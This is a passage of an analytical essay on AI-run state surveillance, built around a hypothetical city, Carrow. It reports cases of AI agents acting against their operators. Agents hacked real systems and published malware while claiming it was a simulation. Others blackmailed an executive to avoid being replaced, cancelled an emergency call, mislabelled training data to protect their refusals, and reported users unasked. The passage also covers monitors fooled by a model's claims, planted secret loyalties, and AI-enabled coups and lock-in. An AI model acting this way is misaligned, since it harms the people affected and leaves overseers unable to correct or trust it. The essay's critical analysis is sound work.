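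In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case and revised its explanation. It still says the break-ins would not have happened if the test machines had been offline, but it now also blames the models for recklessness and for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. One model, Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers then replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model acknowledged that it might do harm and attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

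In a simulated version of this case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs would have missed the original incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. A city that used one AI to check another's explanations could be misled in the same way.

The AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access for a hacking challenge. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models. In ten of these attempts, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 attempts. In the worst case, an agent used several fake online identities to pressure a volunteer programmer to accept malicious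 code, but the programmer refused. Some of the agents had faulty instructions that seemed to leave no permitted solution, but others took unauthorised actions even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Google and Meta have reported similar break-ins by models that were online by mistake. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions. The problem is therefore not confined to one company's training methods.

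### Blackmail by an email monitor

In an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, the AI's job was closer to surveillance. Sixteen models from several companies each played an agent that monitored all the email at a fictional firm and could send messages without approval. Their instructions set the goal of serving American interests. The agent learned from the emails that the firm was moving away from that goal, that an executive called Kyle was about to have the agent replaced, and that he was having an affair.

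Without being told to, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail Kyle in 96 per cent of test runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent, and its older GPT-4o in 15 per cent. When the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. Instructing the models not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not stop it.

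Posner worried only that officials might blackmail or intimidate people with what a computer search found. In this experiment, the software found the secret and made the threat with no official involved.

The researchers deliberately left the agent few ways to succeed without blackmail. They implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. In a second scenario, which they call "extremely contrived", Kyle was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the agent could cancel the call to the emergency services. Claude Opus 4 cancelled it in 65 per cent of attempts. Carrow's agent also decides which alerts to send, and a missing alert can harm someone, just as a false one can.

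It is hard to know whether the models treated any of this as real. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider this before acting, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the cases where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was a test. This suggests that artificial tests can underestimate the problem, although what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

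Newer Claude models do much better on this test. According to The Next Web (2026), every one since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the earlier failures probably came from a gap in safety training. That training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so the models had little practice at behaving well while using tools such as email. They then seem to have fallen back on patterns from the text they first learned from, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI.

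Showing an older Claude model thousands of examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well.

A score of zero on one test is limited evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios like the test, but behaved badly in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that when Anthropic researchers suppressed the activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero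 to about 7 per cent.

### Reporting people without being asked

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that in tests the model sometimes tried to report users who appeared to be committing a serious offence. When the model had access to a computer and an instruction such as "take initiative", it often locked the user out or emailed the police and journalists.

Later models rarely go that far. Lynch and colleagues put 13 of them in a simulated AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result and had told its AI assistant to drop the matter. Across 260 runs, 20 per model, the assistant sent confidential information outside the company nine times, and no model did so more than three times. Some responses were subtler. In an earlier run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors but found that the company had blocked this. It then gave a nervous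 junior employee the evidence and helped her word a question about it for a chat channel shared with researchers at other AI companies.

Many people would sympathise with the assistant in that story, but Carrow's agent reads a million people's messages and would find signs of tax evasion, drug use and undeclared work as well as violence. If it reported these to the relevant authorities unasked, a system the city had approved to prevent attacks would start enforcing every law, though no official had decided that it should. It would also report people it had flagged by mistake. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should not act "as an enforcer of laws or morality", and under Anthropic's, Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue instead.

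An AI that objects to surveillance could also mislead its operator. Lynch and colleagues gave models records in which another AI had refused an order, in some cases an order to help maintain a system for monitoring citizens. The models had to label whether the AI in each record had obeyed. When Claude Mythos Preview learned that an honest label would help to train such refusals away, it gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. When an honest label would instead help to encourage them, the rate fell to 16.7 per cent. Giving it the option to decline reduced the false labels to 4.4 per cent. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the lower rates they found for other companies' models don't show that those models are more honest in general.

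In Carrow, a model with this tendency might secretly lower the scores of peaceful protesters. This would spare them a visit from the police, and opponents of the system might welcome it. But the department would be acting on false scores and would not know whom else the model was protecting. A model that openly refused would protect the protesters less, but the department, and perhaps a court, could consider its objection.

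### Carrow tells its agent to reduce unrest

Suppose Carrow's security department tells its agent to reduce unrest and judges it by how many people attend unauthorised protests each month. The agent can read residents' messages and send alerts to patrols. It finds that one woman organises most of the marches and that she once joked in a message about burning down the town hall. On the morning of the next march, it sends a patrol an alert that quotes the joke but omits the laughing reply to it. Officers detain her for six hours, few people turn up to the march, and the monthly attendance figure falls.

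The agent in this story does not seek power for itself or for the city's rulers. The story does, however, depend on five assumptions:

1. The department asks for a result and does not specify which methods are allowed.
2. The methods it had in mind do not produce that result.
3. Patrols act on alerts without checking the evidence behind them.
4. Neither the agent's training nor any monitoring stops it.
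5. The department would have refused if the agent had asked first.

The first assumption is easy to believe, since officials already set such targets for people. The agents who raided Woodburn reportedly had orders to aim for eight arrests a day. The second assumption is plausible too. Unrest depends on things like prices, elections and police conduct, which the AI agent can't change, so limiting unrest may resemble the 198 unsolved tasks more than an ordinary office job. Unlike those tasks, it also never ends, because there could always be another protest.

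The third assumption depends on staffing. A sergeant with 72 seconds for each alert would probably read the quotation but not the conversation around it. If the sergeant had to open the original messages before sending anyone, this version of the story would fail. The agent could also try to blackmail the organiser, but it would need to be able to write to residents, and the department has no obvious reason to allow that.

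The fourth assumption is the most doubtful. Newer models misbehave less, and monitoring software would have caught much of what happened at OpenAI. But Carrow uses its agent constantly. If the agent handled 1,000 cases a night and took an unapproved step in one of every 100,000, the city would still have three or four such incidents a year.

If the fifth assumption is false and the department would gladly have ordered the detention itself, the danger is that the department is misusing the system, and the agent has only anticipated its wishes. In practice, this is hard to tell apart from an agent acting outside its operators' intent, because a department that rewards falling numbers has little reason to ask how the agent achieved them.

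An agent that can classify events might also record a protest as a street festival, which would improve the figures without directly harming anyone. This seems more likely than a plot against an organiser, since most reward hacking, OpenAI notes, consists of simple shortcuts. The department would then believe that the city was calmer than it was.

### From hacking tests to city systems

In every 2026 break-in described above, someone had told the models to hack something, which is why Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Carrow's agent has no such order, so this is a good reason to doubt that a surveillance agent would break into other computers. It is less persuasive against the broader worry that agents will act outside their operators' intent, because the blackmail experiment began with routine office work. The agents that Ko and colleagues tested also identified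 people when asked only for an ordinary analysis, and a surveillance system could easily take the same unrequested step.

The companies had also switched off safeguards that their customers normally get. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make its models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same hacking test. Carrow would get this benefit only if it kept those protections. Governments may prefer to run models on their own closed networks. The supplier can't watch what happens there, as Anthropic couldn't at the Pentagon, so the government has to do the monitoring itself.

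Critics also blame the test set-ups. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, says such incidents are preventable and that OpenAI could have had another AI read the agents' output, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*. He is probably right, but OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's most experienced AI companies, and a city police department could make the same mistakes with connections and monitoring. Flock left dozens of cameras open to the internet through similar carelessness.

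None of these incidents involved a state surveillance system, and AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Lynch and colleagues do report one smaller case in ordinary use. After a volunteer on a free software project rejected a change offered by an AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

A similar act by a police system would be harder to spot. The volunteer could read the attack and knew what had provoked it, but Carrow's organiser would know only that a patrol had come to her door. If she complained, the department would probably find a real quotation in her file and treat the alert as an ordinary false positive. OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct what their agents had done because they had recorded each step in detail, including the models' written reasoning. If Carrow stored only the finished alerts,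 its investigators could not find out why the agent had chosen her.

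## Does automated control make a regime permanent or easier to seize?

If Carrow's agent can shrink a march by having one organiser detained, a government that ran the same system nationwide might rarely face a large march. Some writers conclude that automated control could keep a regime in power indefinitely. Others think it makes a ruler easier to overthrow, because whoever takes over the system also gains control of the country.

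### The argument for permanence

Researchers use the term lock-in for a political order that becomes so stable that nothing is likely to change it. The argument that AI could lock in a dictatorship goes roughly like this:

1. A regime falls because the public revolts, its own officials turn on it, a successor changes course, or foreign powers force it out.
2. AI surveillance finds rebels and plotters before they can act.
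3. AI enforcement carries out orders that officials might refuse.
4. AI can keep pursuing a ruler's goals after the ruler dies.
5. No foreign power is able to intervene.
6. The regime could therefore last indefinitely.

The economist Bryan Caplan considers a similar list, taken from George Orwell, in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He concludes that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century were mostly not bound to be short-lived. Nazi rule ended only with military defeat. Stalin and Mao stayed in power until they died, even while millions of their people starved. Change came under later leaders, who no longer thought the system justified the loss of lives and wealth.

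Caplan nevertheless argues that better surveillance would not have made these states last longer, because the public was already under control. After Stalin's death, the Soviet Union could keep people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The danger to the system came instead from sceptics inside the party who hid their doubts until they reached the top. Caplan therefore worries more about technologies that might solve succession, such as brain scans that expose disloyal officials or medicine that keeps a dictator alive for centuries.

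Language models weaken this objection somewhat, because a program that reads 20 years of an official's messages might detect doubts that a camera would miss. Suppose 20 of a country's 2,000 senior officials are secret sceptics, and the program flags 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 18 sceptics and 99 loyal officials. A ruthless ruler might purge all 117, but the remaining officials would learn that loyalty does not protect them and would have a reason to plot. The program also can't find doubts an official doesn't have yet. Caplan notes that Mikhail Gorbachev's full intentions are still unclear, and he may not have known in 1985 how far his reforms would go.

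In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how an institution could avoid human successors altogether. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The institution could store its founders' goals in AI systems that judge new cases as the founders would have. It could keep many copies of these systems in different places, use error correction to stop them from changing, and check its AI officials against the originals. The researchers think such an institution could last for millions of years. They argue only that this is feasible, and they assume that developers can make AI reliably pursue the goals they intend and that no rival can destroy the institution.

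Holden Karnofsky has relied on lock-in in his writing about AI, but he counts it among the weakest points of his case. He calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes.

Lasting indefinitely is much harder than lasting a long time. If a regime has the same chance r of falling every year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)^n. At 2 per cent a year, it has a 13 per cent chance of surviving a century. If AI reduced the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent, that chance would rise to 61 per cent, but the chance of surviving a thousand years would still be below 1 per cent. To have an even chance of lasting that long, the regime would need to keep the risk at about 0.07 per cent a year.

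Foreign countries make such a low risk hard to achieve. According to Caplan, party elites in the Soviet Union and China lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind countries that keep learning from one another. He thinks a totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no other countries to fall behind.

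Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits these are guesses, but they show how much of his concern depends on politics. A country with excellent surveillance would not meet his main condition for permanence while other countries remained.

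### The ruler as a puppet

The historian Yuval Noah Harari draws almost the opposite conclusion, although he also fears AI surveillance. His argument has four steps:

1. The people most likely to overthrow an autocrat are the autocrat's own subordinates.
2. An autocrat who relies on AI for information and enforcement gives it the kind of power that subordinates used to have.
3. In a centralised state, controlling the ruler is enough to control the government.
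4. An AI could therefore take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy.

In the SpotMedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that in a dictatorship an AI would only need to manipulate "a single paranoid individual". He argues that an AI that learned to manipulate the US president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press.

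There is good evidence that subordinates are the main threat to authoritarian rulers. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed only 32. The same figures could support the view that automated control makes a regime permanent, because an AI that reads the generals' messages protects the ruler against this threat. Whether this makes the ruler safer depends on how far the ruler can trust the AI.

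Harari's book *Nexus* (2024) describes how the Roman emperor Tiberius lost control of his information. After he withdrew to the island of Capri, Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of what reached him there. But Tiberius eventually had Sejanus executed. According to the ancient historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law had got a letter to him. A ruler is much harder to manipulate if even one independent source can still reach him.

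An AI could mislead a ruler without plotting anything. If Carrow's agent recorded protests as street festivals to improve its figures, the mayor who relied on those figures would lose some control to the agent, though far less than in a takeover.

Harari admits that one condition for an algorithmic takeover has not yet been met. The people at the top must first develop "enough trust in the algorithm", as he puts it in a separate talk. A paranoid ruler may never trust it that much, and the partial shutdown of the cameras around Putin suggests that Russia's security services are wary too.

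Such a ruler might instead trust the officials who explain the technology. Semafor's *Russia’s spy agency tightens control of internet, sparking elite pushback* (2026) quotes one assessment that describes the FSB as "adept at manipulating the internet-illiterate Putin", who tends to accept its advice. If that is accurate, a human adviser may be best able to exploit a ruler's dependence on AI.

### A coup with fewer plotters

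*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people could use AI to seize power. Leaders and plotters have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. If AI does the work of soldiers, police officers and administrators, a few people who control it could take over a state.

The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly make government AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty and wait until the government depends on it, and researchers have already planted similar hidden triggers in models. Or a small group, perhaps inside an AI company, could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan the coup and break into opponents' networks.

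A coup is easier to keep secret when it needs fewer plotters. If it needs 50 officers and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 92 per cent. With four plotters, the chance is 19 per cent. The exact figures mean little, because real officers influence one another.

Suppose the interior minister of Carrow's country secretly controls a national version of the city's system. On the morning of the coup, the minister blocks the phones of the president's guards, flags loyal commanders as suspects and tells the president that all is quiet. Some of this would help even if most soldiers were still human. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups succeed when plotters convince the rest of the army that they have already won, which is why they often seize a broadcasting station. Controlling what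 every officer sees on a phone would be more useful for this than controlling a radio studio.

Nobody is known to have carried out a coup this way. The minister would still need banks, garrisons and foreign governments to accept the new regime. The plotters would also have to trust their own AI. A reader commenting on the online version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that an AI with its own goals could very easily take power from the plotters, since they could not easily use other people to control it. Harari's scenario and the human coup could therefore happen together.

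### Officials who refuse orders

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had assembled thousands of police and soldiers, but local leaders let the march go ahead. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The regime had plenty of information, since its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and even more informers.

Harari writes that Romania's secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers, and he warns that AI would let a future dictator monitor everyone without them. But Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, lost power in December 1989 within a week of the first protests, after the army changed sides. More surveillance might have caught more protesters, but it would not have made the soldiers obey.

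Refusal can also stop a coup. In August 1991, hardliners who had detained Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed.

These cases make automated enforcement the most important step in the argument for permanence, but it is one of the least developed. Software can already send warnings, refuse to sell tickets and cut off phones without an official's help, but arresting a crowd still takes people. Xinjiang's platform relies on officials who visit households, and the Golden Shield network did not save money on policing.

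A government may not have to automate arrests to avoid a mutiny. Soldiers in Leipzig might have refused to shoot, but they faced that choice only because a crowd had formed. If software blocks the organisers' phones and stops their trains the night before a protest, the government does not have to give an order so terrible that officers might refuse it. Each person involved does something small, such as approving a list or maintaining a server. Evidence from China that surveillance reduces protest is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

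Automated control still requires cooperation. Engineers have to repair the cameras, update the models and keep the data centres running, and they could refuse or sabotage the work. But a regime needs far fewer engineers than it once needed soldiers and informers, so a ruler can pay them well and watch them closely. AI models might also refuse, since some companies train them to reject certain orders, but a government that trains its own model can omit that training.

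### Rival agencies in Russia

Many autocrats protect themselves by having several security agencies watch one another. The political scientist James Quinlivan calls such methods "coup-proofing", and his 1999 article of that name describes how Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia built parallel armed forces and overlapping security services. If each agency has its own informers and reports to the ruler separately, no single agency can easily deceive the ruler. A dictatorship can therefore have one ruler and still have many sources of information, which is a serious objection to Harari.

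Russia's government seems to be divided over digital control. Charter97 (2026) reports that a Russian official who works on the state's digital infrastructure described a "quiet war" to *The New York Times*. The digital ministry wants AI to automate much of the work of gathering and analysing information. The FSB's Second Service, which handles political repression, prefers older methods, even if that means switching off technology that cost billions. The official thinks this is partly because the FSB would need fewer people if machines did the work. Both sides compete for Putin's attention, according to Glavcom's account of the same article.

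This account comes from one anonymous official who appears to be on the technocrats' side. Separate reporting by the *Financial Times* also points to a dispute but suggests the two sides are far from equal. Two former senior Kremlin officials told the newspaper that the presidential administration had opposed the FSB's internet shutdowns because it feared public anger before the September elections. Haqqin.az, citing an earlier investigation by the news site The Bell, reports that the Second Service had nevertheless gained control over the Russian internet with Putin's consent by the summer of 2025. The analyst Alexandra Prokopenko said civilian officials had no leverage to reverse this. A digital-rights lawyer quoted by InternetUA said the FSB had in effect received the main switch for the country's internet.

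A rival without leverage can complain to the ruler, as Tiberius's sister-in-law did, but it can't stop the stronger agency from acting. These reports contain no evidence that Putin created the dispute as a safeguard, and ministries everywhere fight over budgets and staff.

The rivalry between the digital ministry and the FSB gives ordinary Russians little protection, because the two disagree about who should control the public and with what tools. The ministry is not a liberal opponent of the FSB. *Russia's Ministry of Control* (Soldatov and Borogan, 2026) describes how the ministry is changing to establish control over the internet industry.

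AI could also weaken such rivalries by making the agencies rely on the same data or model. If the FSB, the police and the presidential guard all used the digital ministry's planned national camera platform, a false record in it would reach the president through three agencies that seemed to confirm one another. The same could happen if they all used the same AI model to write their reports. Combining the data therefore gives an autocrat better control of the public but less protection from insiders.

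### How a democracy could centralise

Harari's contrast between dictatorships and democracies depends on courts, legislatures and local governments having real power, but these institutions rely on other people to carry out their decisions. A judge can order the police to restore a phone connection, but the order may have no effect if the head of government controls a system that carries out instructions without officials.

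On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and within three hours the 190 members present, out of 300, had voted unanimously to end it. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not done so.

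If Yoon had been able to block lawmakers' phones and stop their cars automatically, he would only have had to keep 40 of those 190 away to defeat the vote, which needed 151. South Korea's democracy survived partly because it had an independent parliament, as Harari would expect, but also because the president still needed soldiers to act for him. A democracy with one automated police system could lose that need for human cooperation without changing its constitution.

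Most democracies are still much harder to control from one point than Russia is. American police forces, for example, answer to thousands of different local governments. A shared supplier such as Flock can reduce that separation, because legally independent forces may depend on the same company's software. But someone who compromised the supplier would not control the courts or the press, so compromising it would be only part of a takeover.

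### Loyal AI and the upgrade problem

A regime can't use AI to stay in power indefinitely unless the AI stays loyal and secure. In tests, AI agents have done things their operators did not order, and developers can't reliably find a hidden trigger in a model someone else has trained. A government that replaced its officials with today's models would therefore be taking a large risk, particularly if it kept no staff who could take over again, although reliable AI may still be possible.

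Better AI might solve the problem, but installing each new model would carry risks like those of a political succession. The ruler would be handing power to a system whose loyalty nobody had tested in office, and the engineers who trained it would have a chance to make it loyal to them. The current model could help check its replacement, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine, but that only works if the current model is trustworthy.

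The regime could stop upgrading once it had a model it trusted. But foreign intelligence services would keep improving their own AI and would eventually be able to break into the old system, which is a new form of Caplan's dilemma. The regime would again be safest in a world without rivals. To be permanent, it would therefore need both AI that stays loyal for centuries and freedom from any outside threat, each of which would be extraordinary.

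### Durable systems and insecure rulers

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the survival of a system of government from the survival of its ruler. *Statistical Reliability Analysis for a Most Dangerous Occupation* (Joseph Saleh, 2019) finds that 43 of the 69 emperors of the unified Roman Empire, which lasted until AD 395, died violently. Yet Rome still had emperors after four centuries of murders and coups, because usurpers wanted to take the office rather than abolish it.

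Automated control could have the same effect. Protesters in Carrow would have to organise thousands of people without using their phones, passing a camera or trusting an informer. A deputy in the security department might need only an administrator's password and a few hours in which nobody checks the logs. The system's ability to find and act against many people at once stops the protesters, and it is also why the deputy wants the system. After taking it over, the deputy would have little reason to switch it off.

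Protesters could still benefit from a struggle at the top, as reformers did after Stalin and Mao died, if the new controller happened to be a reformer. This is why Caplan thinks succession matters so much. But a reformer who shut the system down would give up the best protection against officials who preferred the old order.

A ruler could make a takeover harder by requiring two separate agencies to approve any large set of arrests or phone blocks. A single stolen password would then not be enough to seize control, but the ruler would again depend on officials who could refuse.

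## What surveillance costs in privacy and liberty, and what it gains in safety

Suppose the software in Carrow makes no mistakes, no intruder gets in, and the agent does only what the security department orders. Ilse, a librarian, has lived in the city for 20 years. The system has logged her movements and scanned her messages every night, but her score has never passed 12 and no official has opened her file. Whether she has lost anything depends partly on what privacy is.

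### Three accounts of privacy

In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the American legal scholar Alan Westin defined privacy as people's ability to decide what others learn about them, and when. Ilse has clearly lost this, since she never chose to give the police her location and can't take it back. But the definition is too broad, because a neighbour who sees her come home at three in the morning also learns something she didn't choose to reveal, and he has done nothing wrong. The definition may also excuse monitoring that people have little choice but to accept. If every phone contract in Carrow included consent to monitoring, Ilse would have signed one, because she could hardly keep a job without a phone.

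The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy in Context* (2010) that information should stay within the norms of the setting where people shared it. Ilse tells her doctor about her panic attacks so that he can treat her. Writing to a specialist about them still serves that purpose, but the information leaves its setting if Carrow's software reads the same message to judge whether she is dangerous. ICE's use of addresses from the health department is a real example of such a change. Nissenbaum's account also explains why the neighbour did nothing wrong, since people on a street expect to see one another.

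Norms can change, however. After 20 years, Carrow's residents may expect the police to read everything. Nissenbaum answers that a new practice must also serve the purposes of the setting. If patients start hiding symptoms from their doctors, medical care suffers, even if everyone has become used to the scanning. That is a good answer, but it relies on evidence that people do hide things.

The republican account of liberty (unrelated to the American party) starts from the idea that a free person has no master. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. The historian Quentin Skinner has applied this to surveillance. On his view, Ilse is less free if someone can read her email whenever they like, even if they never do. The department has left her alone so far, but it could decide tomorrow that lending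 certain books raises a librarian's score. Her loss therefore depends on who can stop the department. She would lose less if a court could overrule it and voters could remove its leaders, even with the same data in her file.

The republican account explains little of what is wrong with a voyeur watching a stranger through her webcam if he tells nobody and has no power over her. The other two accounts explain that better. But the republican account seems the strongest for state surveillance, because it concerns what a government can do with information. It also avoids Posner's argument about machines that understand nothing, since the department's power over Ilse doesn't depend on what its software understands.

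A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that Ilse's loss is slight, since she has never noticed it, and that preventing one murder might matter more. The case against surveillance is stronger if being watched also changes how people live.

### What people do with privacy

Some people, such as a clerk who wants to expose a corrupt boss, will speak only if they can do so anonymously. When an AI agent can identify the person behind an account for a few dollars, the clerk has to trust that nobody will bother. That risk may keep the clerk silent even if the city never punishes anyone.

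Associations need privacy too. In 1958 the US Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, because members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and been threatened. Carrow could work out a group's membership without asking for a list, by looking up which phones are in the same hall every Tuesday evening.

Protesters have usually been safer in large crowds because the police could not identify everyone. Cameras and phone records take away much of that protection. After China's protests in 2022, for example, officers called people who had covered their faces.

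Surveillance can also make it harder to contest a decision. Ilse would have to know the department had made one, learn the reasons, and talk to a lawyer in private. She can't challenge a score she has never seen, and if the software reads her messages to the lawyer, the department knows her case in advance. Greater accuracy would not solve this, because people often accept the facts and dispute the rule.

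### Evidence that people hold back

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, reading or association because they think they are being watched. It is hard to measure because nobody records what people decide not to read. But Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA in June 2013 gave researchers a date when many people suddenly learned that they might be under surveillance.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared the readership of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after that date. He chose them using a list of terrorism-related terms that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and counted views over 32 months. He removed the article on Hamas, because wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership, and compared the rest with other articles. The corrected figures account for the tendency of each month's readership to resemble the previous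 month's.

| English Wikipedia articles | Fall in views in June 2013 | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism-related topics | 24% | |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive of these | 26% | 25% |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% | 7% |
| All articles | 15% | |

After subtracting the general decline, Penney attributes about ten percentage points of the fall to surveillance. The size of the effect depends on the method, because the sensitive articles fell seven points more than the security articles before the correction and 18 points more after it. Readership of the 47 articles had been growing by about 41,000 views a month, and afterwards it shrank by about 26,000 a month.

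That later decline is the more doubtful result. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That move could explain part of a gradual decline, but not easily a sudden drop in one month, and the security articles did not show a comparable change in trend. Penney's data end in August 2014, so they can't show whether readers came back later. He also could not tell whether they had found the same information elsewhere.

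Many people still read about a sensitive subject after the disclosures when it was in the news, which suggests a limit to the effect. The Hamas article had about 72,000 views in a normal month, but 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, a year after the disclosures.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches in eleven countries for 282 terms that other people had rated for sensitivity. Searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent, according to Penney. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a statistician's response to the news coverage, calls the American effect "small but definite" and describes a headline claiming that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words as a wild exaggeration. Priceonomics reports that people in other countries cut back on searches that were merely embarrassing,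 but Americans did not. This fits the idea that Americans feared their government more than gossip. The fall in searches apparently lasted only a few months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*.

The best evidence on longer-lasting effects comes from East Germany, where the Stasi's district offices recruited informers at different rates. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border, where people were otherwise likely to be similar. After reunification, counties where the Stasi had used more informers had lower trust in other people and in institutions, lower incomes and higher unemployment. An earlier version of the study estimated that election turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without any spying, according to IZA's *The long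 shadow of Stasi spying*.

The comparison could mislead if districts with more informers also differed in other ways, such as how harshly officials treated people. Besides watching people, the Stasi ruined careers and sent people to prison, and its informers were often colleagues or friends. Software that reads messages doesn't require anyone to betray a friend, so it might do less damage to trust between people, though it could still damage trust in the state.

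Most experiments on AI monitoring have concerned work. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), Schlund and Zitek asked students to think up ideas for a theme park while either an AI or a person supposedly monitored them. Those who believed an AI was monitoring them complained more and produced fewer ideas. No published experiment, even from 2025 or 2026, seems to have tested how citizens behave when they know that a government's AI reads their messages. The Wikipedia and Google studies may understate the effect, because the disclosures concerned a distant agency and few readers expected its agents to visit them.

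Some people regard such effects as a benefit. Financial Express quotes Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, as saying that "citizens will be on their best behaviour" because of constant recording. He is probably right that some people would commit fewer crimes. But the readers Penney studied were not committing crimes, and a system that discourages both theft and reading about terrorism does harm that does not appear in crime figures.

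### Cameras and crime

The strongest evidence that surveillance makes people safer concerns cameras in public places. In 2019 Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh, David Farrington and Amanda Thomas combined the results of 76 studies and found that crime fell by 13 per cent in places with CCTV compared with similar places without it. A district with 1,000 crimes a year would have about 130 fewer. According to the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015), which now summarises the review, the effect varied greatly:

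- Crime fell by 37 per cent in car parks and 12 per cent in residential areas, with no significant effect in town centres.
- Drug crime fell by 20 per cent and vehicle and property crime by 14 per cent, but violent crime and disorder did not change significantly.
- Crime fell by 15 per cent where staff actively watched the cameras. Cameras without active monitoring had no significant effect.
- Cameras combined with several other measures, such as better lighting and fences, reduced crime by 34 per cent. Cameras alone had no significant effect.

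The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* reports that just six of the 50 studies that checked found evidence that cameras only move crime nearby, as critics often say. In 15 of the studies, nearby areas seemed to benefit too.

Whether the cameras caused the improvement is less certain, because cities tend to install them after a bad year, when crime often falls anyway. The Center also describes a 2017 review by Alexandrie of seven studies in which chance or outside events helped determine where cameras were installed. These studies found 24 to 28 per cent less crime in streets and some underground stations, but no effect in parking facilities, where Piza and his co-authors had found the largest effect. Both reviews support a modest benefit, but their results differ on where it occurs.

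The finding about active monitoring is the best argument for adding AI. Software doesn't lose concentration as guards do, so AI could actively monitor every camera. But the studies tested people who watched screens and could send help, and an alert won't prevent a crime if no patrol is free to respond. The studies also tested cameras in particular places, so they provide no evidence for tracking every phone or scanning everyone's messages.

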